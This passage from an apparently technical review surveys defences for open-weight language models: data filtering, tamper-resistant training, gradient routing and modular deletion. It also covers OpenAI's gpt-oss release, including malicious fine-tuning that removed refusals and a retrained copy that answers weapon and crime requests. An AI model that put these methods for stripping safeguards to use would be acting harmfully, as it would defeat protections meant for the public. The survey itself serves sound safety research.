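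Filtering training data seems to work for removing facts but not attitudes. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need rare information to be rude or to attempt a harmful task, so it can learn those tendencies from almost any text. By contrast, a laboratory protocol is precise and appears in few documents. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning some kinds of expertise, but it can't make the model behave well.

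### Training models to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is an exception to the argument that nothing in the objective rewards erasure. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. The best-known example is TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance). In tests by Che and colleagues, it was the only unlearning method that largely withstood tampering, ending at 36%. But the model trained with TAR had a conversation score of 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original model, so it had little useful ability left.

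Longer tests have weakened even that result. Che and colleagues stopped at 16 steps. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) continued for up to about 500 steps, at several learning rates and with a slightly newer Llama model. A TAR model still scored 31% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but reached about 62% after an average of 66 steps at the highest. A developer who had tested only at the lowest rate could honestly have reported strong resistance. TAR did slow the attack, since the ELM model needed only 20 steps at the highest rate, but the extra steps would hardly matter to a determined attacker.

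Papers on defences against fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but independent testers have confirmed only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). To compare defences on an equal footing, Hossain and colleagues built a common set of tests for refusals. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of each kind to find effective settings. They counted only attacks that kept at least 90% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost its competence is of little use to a criminal. Another program rated the answers from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful one.

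Every model, including five with special defences, reached at least 0.74 under the worst attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the score under the worst attack by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Eight percentage points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

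Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models. On the two instruction-tuned models, four defences changed the average score under malicious attack by no more than 0.04. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general ability and still left them easy to misuse. TAR reduced the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

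These tests concern refusals, and the team did not evaluate models made safe by ignorance. They are therefore no evidence against filtering.

### When suppression raises the cost

Some defences work against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues repeated part of their study with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. A defence called Booster, adjusted for this setting, reduced the harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The score for the base version of Llama 3 8B fell less, from 0.56 to 0.41. At full strength, the attack brought the scores of all the defended models back to at least 0.82. Such a defence could help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages without noticing that a few are harmful, but it would do little against someone who wants the harmful behaviour.

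Suppression also lasts longer when the developer controls the fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that limits how far fine-tuning can move the first five tokens of a reply from the original model's. Training on 100 harmful examples normally raised the rate of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to 88.9%. With the new objective, the rate was 4.6%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks nearly as well. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can impose this objective on every customer, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use a different training program.

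Rosati and colleagues offer a theory of how much a developer can achieve by changing the weights alone. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best methods that follow only its slope are guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest value after roughly

k ≈ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε)

steps. Here θ₀ stands for the published weights, θ* for weights at which the harmful ability works, and L for how sharply the loss curves. The loss of a real network has a more complicated shape, but the number of steps still depends on L and on the distance from θ₀ to θ*. A developer who wants a larger k must increase one of them.

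A pretrained model's weights already lie close to weights that perform many new tasks, and methods designed to increase this distance have not worked well. One would expect this if suppression adds only a small wrapper. Rosati and colleagues therefore tried to increase L, which measures how sharply the loss can curve. Their method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges some of the factors by which selected weight matrices stretch their inputs, then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers stay the same, but the loss curves so sharply that fine-tuning has to proceed in tiny steps. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds.

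SpecDef slows fine-tuning by people who don't know about the defence. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands it can restore fast training, though this increases the model's size proportionally. Their proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, so they recommend such defences for preventing accidents and casual misuse, and conclude that security against skilled attackers will require a different kind of method. Filtering the pretraining data may be one, because it plausibly increases the distance that fine-tuning has to cover, since a model that never read the material has to learn it rather than just start using it again.

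## Training hazardous knowledge into parameters that can be removed

Filtering training data keeps hazardous text from every version of a model, including one the developer might want to offer to vaccine researchers. Since 2024, several groups have tried training a model on such text while directing what it learns into a designated set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. If this works, the developer can withhold knowledge of virology, as Meta withheld Llama 3's speech encoder.

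### Why knowledge has no place of its own

Subjects share weights in a language model because each step of ordinary training adjusts every weight that affected the prediction, whatever the text was about. A developer might still hope to find where a finished model stores a fact and cut it out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption behind this hope on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located facts by causal tracing. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copied internal vectors from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

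T = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy).

Layers with a high T seem to carry the fact. If tracing shows where to intervene, changing the weights in those layers should be the best way to change the fact. The team tested this on 652 facts and found almost no connection between a layer's T and how well editing that layer worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, because some layers are easier to edit whatever the fact. Adding T raised the figure to 94.8%. The team also tried other variants, such as erasing facts instead of replacing them. Across all the variants and editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

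Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can override information from others. A developer who suppresses a fact by editing some weights therefore can't conclude that the fact was stored there, or that nothing remains elsewhere. The study covered only short factual statements in English, and the results might differ for skills or for larger models.

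Some abilities seem to depend on small parts of a model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling particular attention heads, the units that draw information from other tokens, can damage chosen abilities. However, the purpose was to locate the abilities, which the paper distinguishes from reliably removing knowledge.

### Gradient routing

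In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) decide before training where the hazardous knowledge will go. They add extra units to some of the model's layers, train the model from scratch while restricting which weights the labelled hazardous text can change, and then delete the extra units. A short round of fine-tuning on harmless text repairs some of the damage.

In its simplest form, the method divides the weights into θ_keep and θ_cut. After reading a text x, the program updates them by

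θ_keep ← θ_keep − η (1 − m(x)) ∇_keep L(x)

θ_cut ← θ_cut − η ∇_cut L(x),

where L is the loss, each ∇ is its gradient with respect to those weights, and η is the learning rate. The mask m(x) is 1 if x has a hazardous label and 0 otherwise. Labelled hazardous text can therefore change only θ_cut.

Suppose a model has one weight of each kind, a in θ_keep and b in θ_cut. Its answer to a hazardous question is a + b, and the correct answer is 1. With the loss ½(a + b − 1)², the gradient for either weight is a + b − 1. Both weights start at 0, and η is 0.5.

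- **Ordinary training.** One example moves both weights to 0.5, and the model answers correctly. Deleting b leaves an answer of 0.5, so half of the knowledge survives.
- **Routing with labels.** The first example moves b to 0.5 and the second moves it to 0.75, while a stays at 0. Deleting b leaves an answer of 0.
- **A missed label.** After those two examples, the model reads a third that nobody has labelled. Both weights can now change, but the remaining error is only 0.25, so each moves by 0.125. Deleting b leaves 0.125.

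If the developer had filtered out the two labelled examples and trained normally on the third, the model would have answered 1. Routing handles the missed label better because b already accounts for most of the answer, so there is little error left to change a. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Absorption is only partial in a real network, because thousands of weights contribute to each prediction and many of them are also used for harmless text.

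The researchers found a clear sign of absorption in a model with 303 million parameters. During training, they routed the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal vectors. The words most closely aligned with that position later included "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. By contrast, an older design that sent each text to only one of two separate modules showed no absorption, because unlabelled target text trained only the module the researchers kept.

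The original method doesn't mask the weight updates directly. It masks the signals that training sends backwards through the network to work out how each internal value v affected the loss:

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · (∂̃L/∂̃u) · (∂u/∂v).

The sum runs over the values u that the network computes directly from v, and the tildes mark derivatives that include the mask. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, while an α of 0 blocks the gradient along one path for that example. The model's predictions during training still use all the weights.

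Cloud and colleagues first tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The target was the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When some of these stories lacked labels, routing removed the knowledge more thoroughly than filtering, even after the team retrained the models on 64 target stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did about as well as RMU once the team corrected for routing's damage to general performance. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal vectors for the target text.

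A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the chosen units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The deletion had damaged the whole model, and the team needed 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text to repair it. After further retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. This difference of 0.15 shows that some of the removal was specific to biology, but it is small compared with the damage immediately after deletion.

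### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues described an improved version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. SGTM masks the weight updates, as in the two formulas above. The earlier version masked the backward signals, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let hazardous text change some of the weights that the developer would keep. SGTM also sets θ_cut to zero when the model trains on text confidently labelled as harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without those weights. Text with no confident label updates all the weights as usual.

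To measure the effect of missing labels, the team trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and just 965,000 Spanish tokens. The team calls the ratio of these numbers leakage:

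965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

Leakage stayed at or below 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Under filtering, leakage would be 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less.

The second experiment removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. In each layer, the team reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed articles classified as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

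The table expresses each loss of performance as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model would have reached the same performance with 5% less training compute. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed during adversarial fine-tuning to predict biology as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Penalty on general subjects | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on biology | Biology tokens to relearn |
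|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95–96% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 95–96% | 92 million |
| RMU | not given | not given | not given | 13 million |

The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because the team replaced the discarded articles with more general text. SGTM reduces general ability somewhat (the paper reports 5% in one place and 6% in another), but it removes slightly more biology than the strict filter and preserves much more of the related sciences.

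The relearning figures give a rough recovery cost. Wikipedia contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so if the model read each article once,

R ≈ 92 / 137 ≈ 0.67 for SGTM, and R ≈ 13 / 137 ≈ 0.09 for RMU.

An R of 0.67 is far higher than the values for suppressed abilities in earlier sections, and it means the published weights would save an attacker only about a third of the biology text. But the model is tiny, and the attacker only has to match its poor grasp of biology. Shilov and colleagues also compared SGTM with filtered models that they had stopped training early, so that all the models were equally good at general subjects. SGTM's loss on biology fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, and then the two followed about the same course. The researchers take this as a sign that SGTM erases some of the knowledge only superficially.

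The method could produce a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for the public from a single training run. In the main experiment, however, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%, because so few weights could learn from the biology articles. Letting those articles update some shared weights, and reserving more units for biology, lowered this penalty to 30%. But it also lowered the biology penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%, so a developer who wants a better full model has to accept that more of the knowledge stays in the public one.

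### FlexOlmo

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia et al., 2025) separates knowledge for a different reason, which is to give data owners control over how their data is used. A hospital or publisher may want to contribute to a language model without handing over its data, and may later want to withdraw.

Like Llama 4, FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The team, led by the Allen Institute for AI, first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. A data owner takes a copy, freezes its weights, adds a new expert, and trains that expert and the router row that selects it on private text. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the experts work together when combined. The full version has one public expert and seven others, with 37 billion parameters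 altogether. The team used stand-ins for private data, including news, computer code and Reddit posts.

Withdrawing a dataset means deleting its expert and the matching row of the router. Since no other weights were trained on that data, this removes the data's influence completely, just as leaving out an adapter trained on a frozen Llama 3 would. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks stayed about the same.

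However, removing the data doesn't necessarily remove the ability. The public model was trained without news articles but still scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 77.7 for the expert trained on news and 80.7 for the full system. The gap was much larger in mathematics, where the public model scored 8.1 and the combined model scored 50.7 in a smaller version of the experiment with four experts. The effect of deleting an expert therefore depends on what the rest of the model has learned from other text.

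Shi and colleagues also tested whether an expert leaks its private training text. They gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many the models continued almost word for word. FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert did this for 0.7% of the documents, and the public model did it for 0.1%. Owners of sensitive records may find even 0.7% too high, and the team recommends privacy-preserving training for them.

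### Larger tests in 2026

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. In one experiment, they trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could then switch the modules on or off for different customers, or delete them before releasing the weights.

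In tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM closely matched models trained on filtered data. As the models grew, removing a subject hurt their performance on that subject more, while their performance on the remaining subjects still fell only slightly. GRAM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning. As in the later SGTM experiments, the team allowed some leakage to make the full model more capable. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, text on the restricted subjects still updated the shared weights half the time.

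All of these methods except FlexOlmo's require the developer to plan the separation before pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge out of finished mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, identifies the experts that each layer uses more often for hazardous text than for general text, adds copies of them, and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the corresponding experts. The developer then deletes the copies.

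REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into parameters that can be deleted, lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the WMDP-Bio questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general knowledge score by less than 3. Some hazardous knowledge stays in the attention layers and other shared parts, which REX doesn't train during the move. Jin and colleagues suppress what remains with a light application of RMU, so the public model depends partly on deletion and partly on the kind of unlearning that fine-tuning easily reverses.

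In the reported experiments, REX resisted ordinary fine-tuning much better than unlearning did. After 250 million tokens, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best unlearned model, but only from 32.4% to 42.8% for REX. With REX, however, the developer reattaches the hazardous experts before this fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so those experts can absorb some of what the model learns. An outsider would fine-tune the public files without them. The result is therefore useful to a developer preparing a release, but weak evidence of how the released model would withstand an attack.

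The developer also has to guard the experts it removed from the public model, because anyone who obtained them could put them back with little or no training. A developer who filters the training data instead has no such weights to guard.

### Incomplete labels and substitute knowledge

The experiments with missing labels may be too favourable, because the unlabelled Spanish stories closely resembled the labelled ones and the reserved weights could easily absorb them. A real classifier may miss a whole type of document, such as laboratory notes that never name the pathogen. The virology experiment is somewhat reassuring, because biology papers remained harder for the model to predict even when the team ignored the 20 routed words. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses monitors with systematic blind spots and models of up to 32 billion parameters,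 but it concerns unwanted behaviour learned in later training rather than knowledge from pretraining.

As *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out, gradient routing relies on the model's own internal representations, while filtering uses a separate classifier. The order of the data therefore matters for gradient routing. In the toy example, an unlabelled text that arrived first would have moved a to 0.5, because b had not yet learned anything. A developer could reduce this risk by presenting labelled examples early, but would still have to test the finished model to see how much had leaked.

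Even with perfect labels, a model could still work out hazardous information from what it is allowed to know. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. They hope routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering could, but accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. Anthropic, where some of GRAM's developers work, warns that some dual-use abilities may be "so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly".

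GRAM's simplest experiment shows how much a model can learn from related text. After the team deleted the parameters for one category of children's stories, the model still predicted that category as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through training. A model that had never read those stories reached 65%. Deletion worked about as well as filtering, but both models learned most of what they needed from the other stories. Technical knowledge is probably harder to learn from related text than children's stories are, as the Wikipedia results suggest. Still, the SGTM and GRAM experiments measure next-token prediction, not whether a model can work out a dangerous procedure by reasoning through many steps. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method, like filtering, to be weak against users who supply the missing information in a prompt.

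### Results from small models

The trend with size is encouraging, but the models were trained on relatively little data. The GRAM tests used the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 100 billion tokens for the largest model. FlexOlmo's public model is only slightly larger and was trained on ten times as much. Longer training gives a model more chances to learn from mislabelled text, and Shilov and colleagues warn that frontier models may need very few examples. They also note that biology's share of their data was probably much larger than the share of truly hazardous text in a normal training set. Absorption is harder when a subject is rare, because the reserved weights have less to learn from.

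Anthropic says it has not tested GRAM at frontier scale or used it in a Claude model. The retraining test for GRAM was also short, using about half a million tokens at every model size. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many tokens to attack their filtered models. Roland and colleagues say the GRAM test models an attacker with limited resources, and they expect that a larger effort would recover part of the removed knowledge.

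## gpt-oss: releasing the post-trained model without the base model

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both are post-trained models that reason in steps and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI withheld the base models it made them from. A base model is an earlier version of the same network, whereas the voice encoders that Kyutai and Mistral withheld are extra parts of their systems.

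### What OpenAI published

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model, which uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and 20.9 billion for the smaller, which uses 3.6 billion. OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, so the larger model fits on a single data-centre processor and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify the models and sell the result. OpenAI also published the tokenizer, software for formatting prompts and example programs for running the models, according to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

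OpenAI held back hazardous knowledge in two ways. It filtered the pretraining data, mainly for dangerous biology, using filters it had built for GPT-4o, and in post-training it taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. Post-training also added abilities, because it included a large amount of reinforcement learning that taught the models to reason and use tools.

On the day of the release, Nathan Lambert pointed out in the Interconnects newsletter post *gpt-oss* that OpenAI had not published the base models, training data or training code.

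### A missing version of the same network

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after post-training but withheld the base model's weights. The download contains every parameter the model uses, unlike Voxtral's, which lacks the voice encoder. The base model would have the same number of parameters, but post-training changed their values.

Post-training started from b and kept most of the knowledge from pretraining, so that knowledge is also in the download. But outsiders can't recover b itself, because the published files give only the sum of b and Δ, and nobody can work out two unknown numbers from their sum. Even someone who knew Δ could recover b only approximately, because OpenAI rounded most of the weights to so few bits.

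Publishing the base model b would have given everyone a model that doesn't refuse but only continues text. Someone who wanted a capable assistant that never refuses would have to teach b to follow instructions and reason, which took OpenAI a great deal of reinforcement learning. The published model, b + Δ, can already do both, so an attacker only has to remove its refusals. This probably makes it a better starting point than b for most malicious purposes.

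### Why a developer might keep the base model

OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement for withholding the base models. Safety may have been one reason, since a developer that has trained a model to refuse may not want to publish a version without that training. A base model is also a better starting point for continued pretraining, for instance on the documents that a filter removed.

Withholding the base model also protects a company's training methods. Anyone with both sets of weights could subtract one from the other and study exactly what post-training changed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was keeping secret the training data and methods behind its most advanced models. That fits this explanation, though the article was not about base models.

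The protection is only partial, because OpenAI published models that display their raw reasoning, and other developers can train their own models on that text. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this the main practical drawback of the release. He expects Chinese companies to copy much of what OpenAI did.

There are also commercial and legal reasons to withhold the base model. Lambert thinks OpenAI was mainly targeting businesses that wanted to try an open model, and few of them have any use for one that only continues text. He also notes that American developers face copyright lawsuits and cannot take back a released model. Base models are good at continuing passages from their training data, so releasing one could give a copyright owner useful evidence.

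Meta, by contrast, published both base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI did the same for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Alibaba published base versions of its smaller Qwen3 models but not of the largest, which has 235 billion parameters. Lambert wrote that anyone following the field would have expected OpenAI to withhold its base models.

### An attempt to bring the base model back

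Within two weeks of the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, a retrained copy of the smaller model. He reasoned that if the weights still held most of the knowledge from pretraining, a small change to them might restore the base model's behaviour.

VentureBeat reports that the new model continued ordinary text and no longer reasoned in steps by default. Its output was more varied, and it answered requests that the original refuses, including requests about weapons and crimes. Morris also gave it excerpts from six books, and it reproduced passages from three of them word for word. He had retrained the model on ordinary web text, which is unlikely to have taught it those books, so it probably memorised the passages in pretraining and kept them through post-training.

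The retraining took four days on eight H200 processors, or 768 processor-hours. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on H100s, which are about equally fast at this kind of work, to train the larger model, and a little over a tenth of that for the smaller one. For compute, this gives

R ≈ 768 / 210,000 ≈ 0.004.

The low figure is consistent with the view that post-training mostly hides what the model learned in pretraining, but it does not show that Morris recovered b. He told critics that he had recovered the base model's "*distribution* with some error", meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, and that he did not claim to have found its weights. Very different sets of weights can produce nearly the same probabilities. Morris had also changed only a few of the post-trained model's layers, so most of its weights kept their post-trained values.

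Some of the post-trained behaviour also remained. When a prompt looked like a conversation with an assistant, the model sometimes answered like a polite chatbot. In OpenAI's prompt format, it could still reason through problems, though less well than before.

Even the claim about probabilities is hard to check, because measuring the error would require b, which only OpenAI has. A model retrained on web text will write something like web text whether or not it has returned to its earlier state, and the book passages are the only reported result that clearly points to pretraining. A better test would apply the same method to a post-trained model whose base version is public, then compare the result with that base version. Morris planned to try his method on other post-trained models, such as Alibaba's Qwen series, some of which have public base versions.

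### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI removed the larger model's refusals and tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They argue that safety testing for earlier open-weight releases was flawed because developers reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, even though an attacker can modify the model first.

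The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed this attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Mowshowitz puts the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b at $4.2 to $8.4 million, so the attacker might be able to pay for a similar training run but would lack OpenAI's data and experience.

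OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, tracks three areas: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The team tested the first two. They left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training would hardly change this.

Further reinforcement learning easily brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% while preserving the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Lambert had expected OpenAI to publish a paper on preventing people from using fine-tuning to remove the model's safety training. Wallace and colleagues instead confirmed that fine-tuning could remove it, as one would expect if refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply.

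#### Biology

Under the framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, search the web and answer specialist biology questions. They compared it with human experts, three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 below High.

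The table summarises the main results, including those of a second version trained for cybersecurity, which the team compared with the ordinary o3.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above |
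| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not measured | – | Three points below |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Not measured | – | Both 0% |

The expert scores are of different types. The 80%, for example, is the score for the experts' most common answer to each question. A strong individual expert scored 63%, which every model beat. OpenAI's model card differs slightly from the paper and ranks o3 first on this test too, perhaps because the paper used a version of gpt-oss from shortly before the release.

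In the first row, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after retraining it beat the experts. A developer that tested only the released version could have mistaken the 0 for a lack of knowledge. The questions on the other biology tests were harmless enough that the model rarely refused, so fine-tuning could improve its scores only by making it more capable. Finding errors in laboratory protocols remained the hardest task, and the model still fell short of the experts even though the team had created extra training data for it.

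Results against the open-weight models were closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but it was about equal to Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and only slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in published protocols. Both before and after fine-tuning, gpt-oss clearly beat all three on the unpublished protocols. The non-profit SecureBio also ran four tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web access.

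Wallace and colleagues also checked whether filtering the pretraining data had made a difference. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After the team removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. This is consistent with the experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues made models resistant by filtering, because they removed nearly all the relevant documents, and a model can still learn a fact when half the documents remain. The two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways that hid an effect. Still, the result gives no evidence that OpenAI's filter removed much dangerous knowledge, so refusals were probably the main safeguard.

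#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges from public competitions, in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. They tested it on harder challenges of the same type and on five simulated computer networks that it had to attack from beginning to end.

After the training, scores on the professional-level challenges were slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused these tasks. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use the web in 74% of its attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that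 many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

No model completed any of the simulated attacks unaided. The paper implies that some models succeeded with hints, but according to the model card, none did.

### The verdict and its critics

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the tests, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues present their results as evidence for that decision and don't claim to settle the model's level of risk.

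For biology, the argument depends heavily on o3. If o3 is below High and the fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable, gpt-oss is below High too. But the margin may have been small. In July 2025, OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose views Mowshowitz reports, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests but saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have been High. He still thought releasing the model made the world safer on balance.

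The real worst case could also be worse than the tested one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had fairly little specialised data and gave the model only simple tools. They did not try training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining, which might have helped more than reinforcement learning on tasks that require knowledge. An attacker can also combine the same published weights with better tools as they appear.

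OpenAI had three outside parties review the method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added the test on unpublished protocols, whose answers a model could not have found online. It did not adopt a proposal to give the model several attempts in all the tests and keep the best one, because it had already done this in some of them and expected little further gain.

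Steven Adler praised OpenAI for doing the fine-tuning, seeking outside advice and saying which advice it had rejected. He noted, however, that the company had promised equally rigorous tests for all its frontier models, then failed to carry them out and quietly dropped the promise. Mowshowitz agreed that such tests should be mandatory for open models, but he doubted OpenAI's second conclusion, that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. One chart looked to him like it showed a potentially substantial jump. He added that gpt-oss is much smaller, faster and cheaper to run than Kimi K2 or the largest Qwen3 model, which test scores alone don't measure.

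Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them web access in their own tests, so OpenAI's comparison probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. In this respect, it probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, which supports the claim that the added risk was small.

A rule based only on added risk sets no fixed limit, and Kyutai's argument for publishing a second voice-cloning model has the same problem. Mowshowitz makes this objection, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. The High threshold is supposed to provide the limit, but it works only if a developer measures the fine-tuned model against it.

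These results also weaken the safety argument for withholding the base models. When OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss, it had already assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals. A base model would give them another version without refusals, but it would lack the reasoning and tool use that made the tested version capable. The remaining safety concern is continued pretraining on hazardous documents, which OpenAI did not test on either version.

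### What researchers can't study

Without the base model, outsiders can't tell which of gpt-oss's properties come from pretraining and which from post-training. If gpt-oss fails to answer a question about a pathogen, for example, the filter may have kept the answer out of its training data, or post-training may have suppressed it. Testing the base model would help distinguish these explanations. It would also show how much reasoning ability the model had before reinforcement learning, and whether refusal training changed the internal computation or only the opening words of a reply.

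The comparison that Qi and colleagues used to locate refusals in Llama also requires the base model, so only OpenAI can repeat it for gpt-oss. Substituting Morris's model would not solve this problem, because the comparison would mix the effects of his training with OpenAI's.

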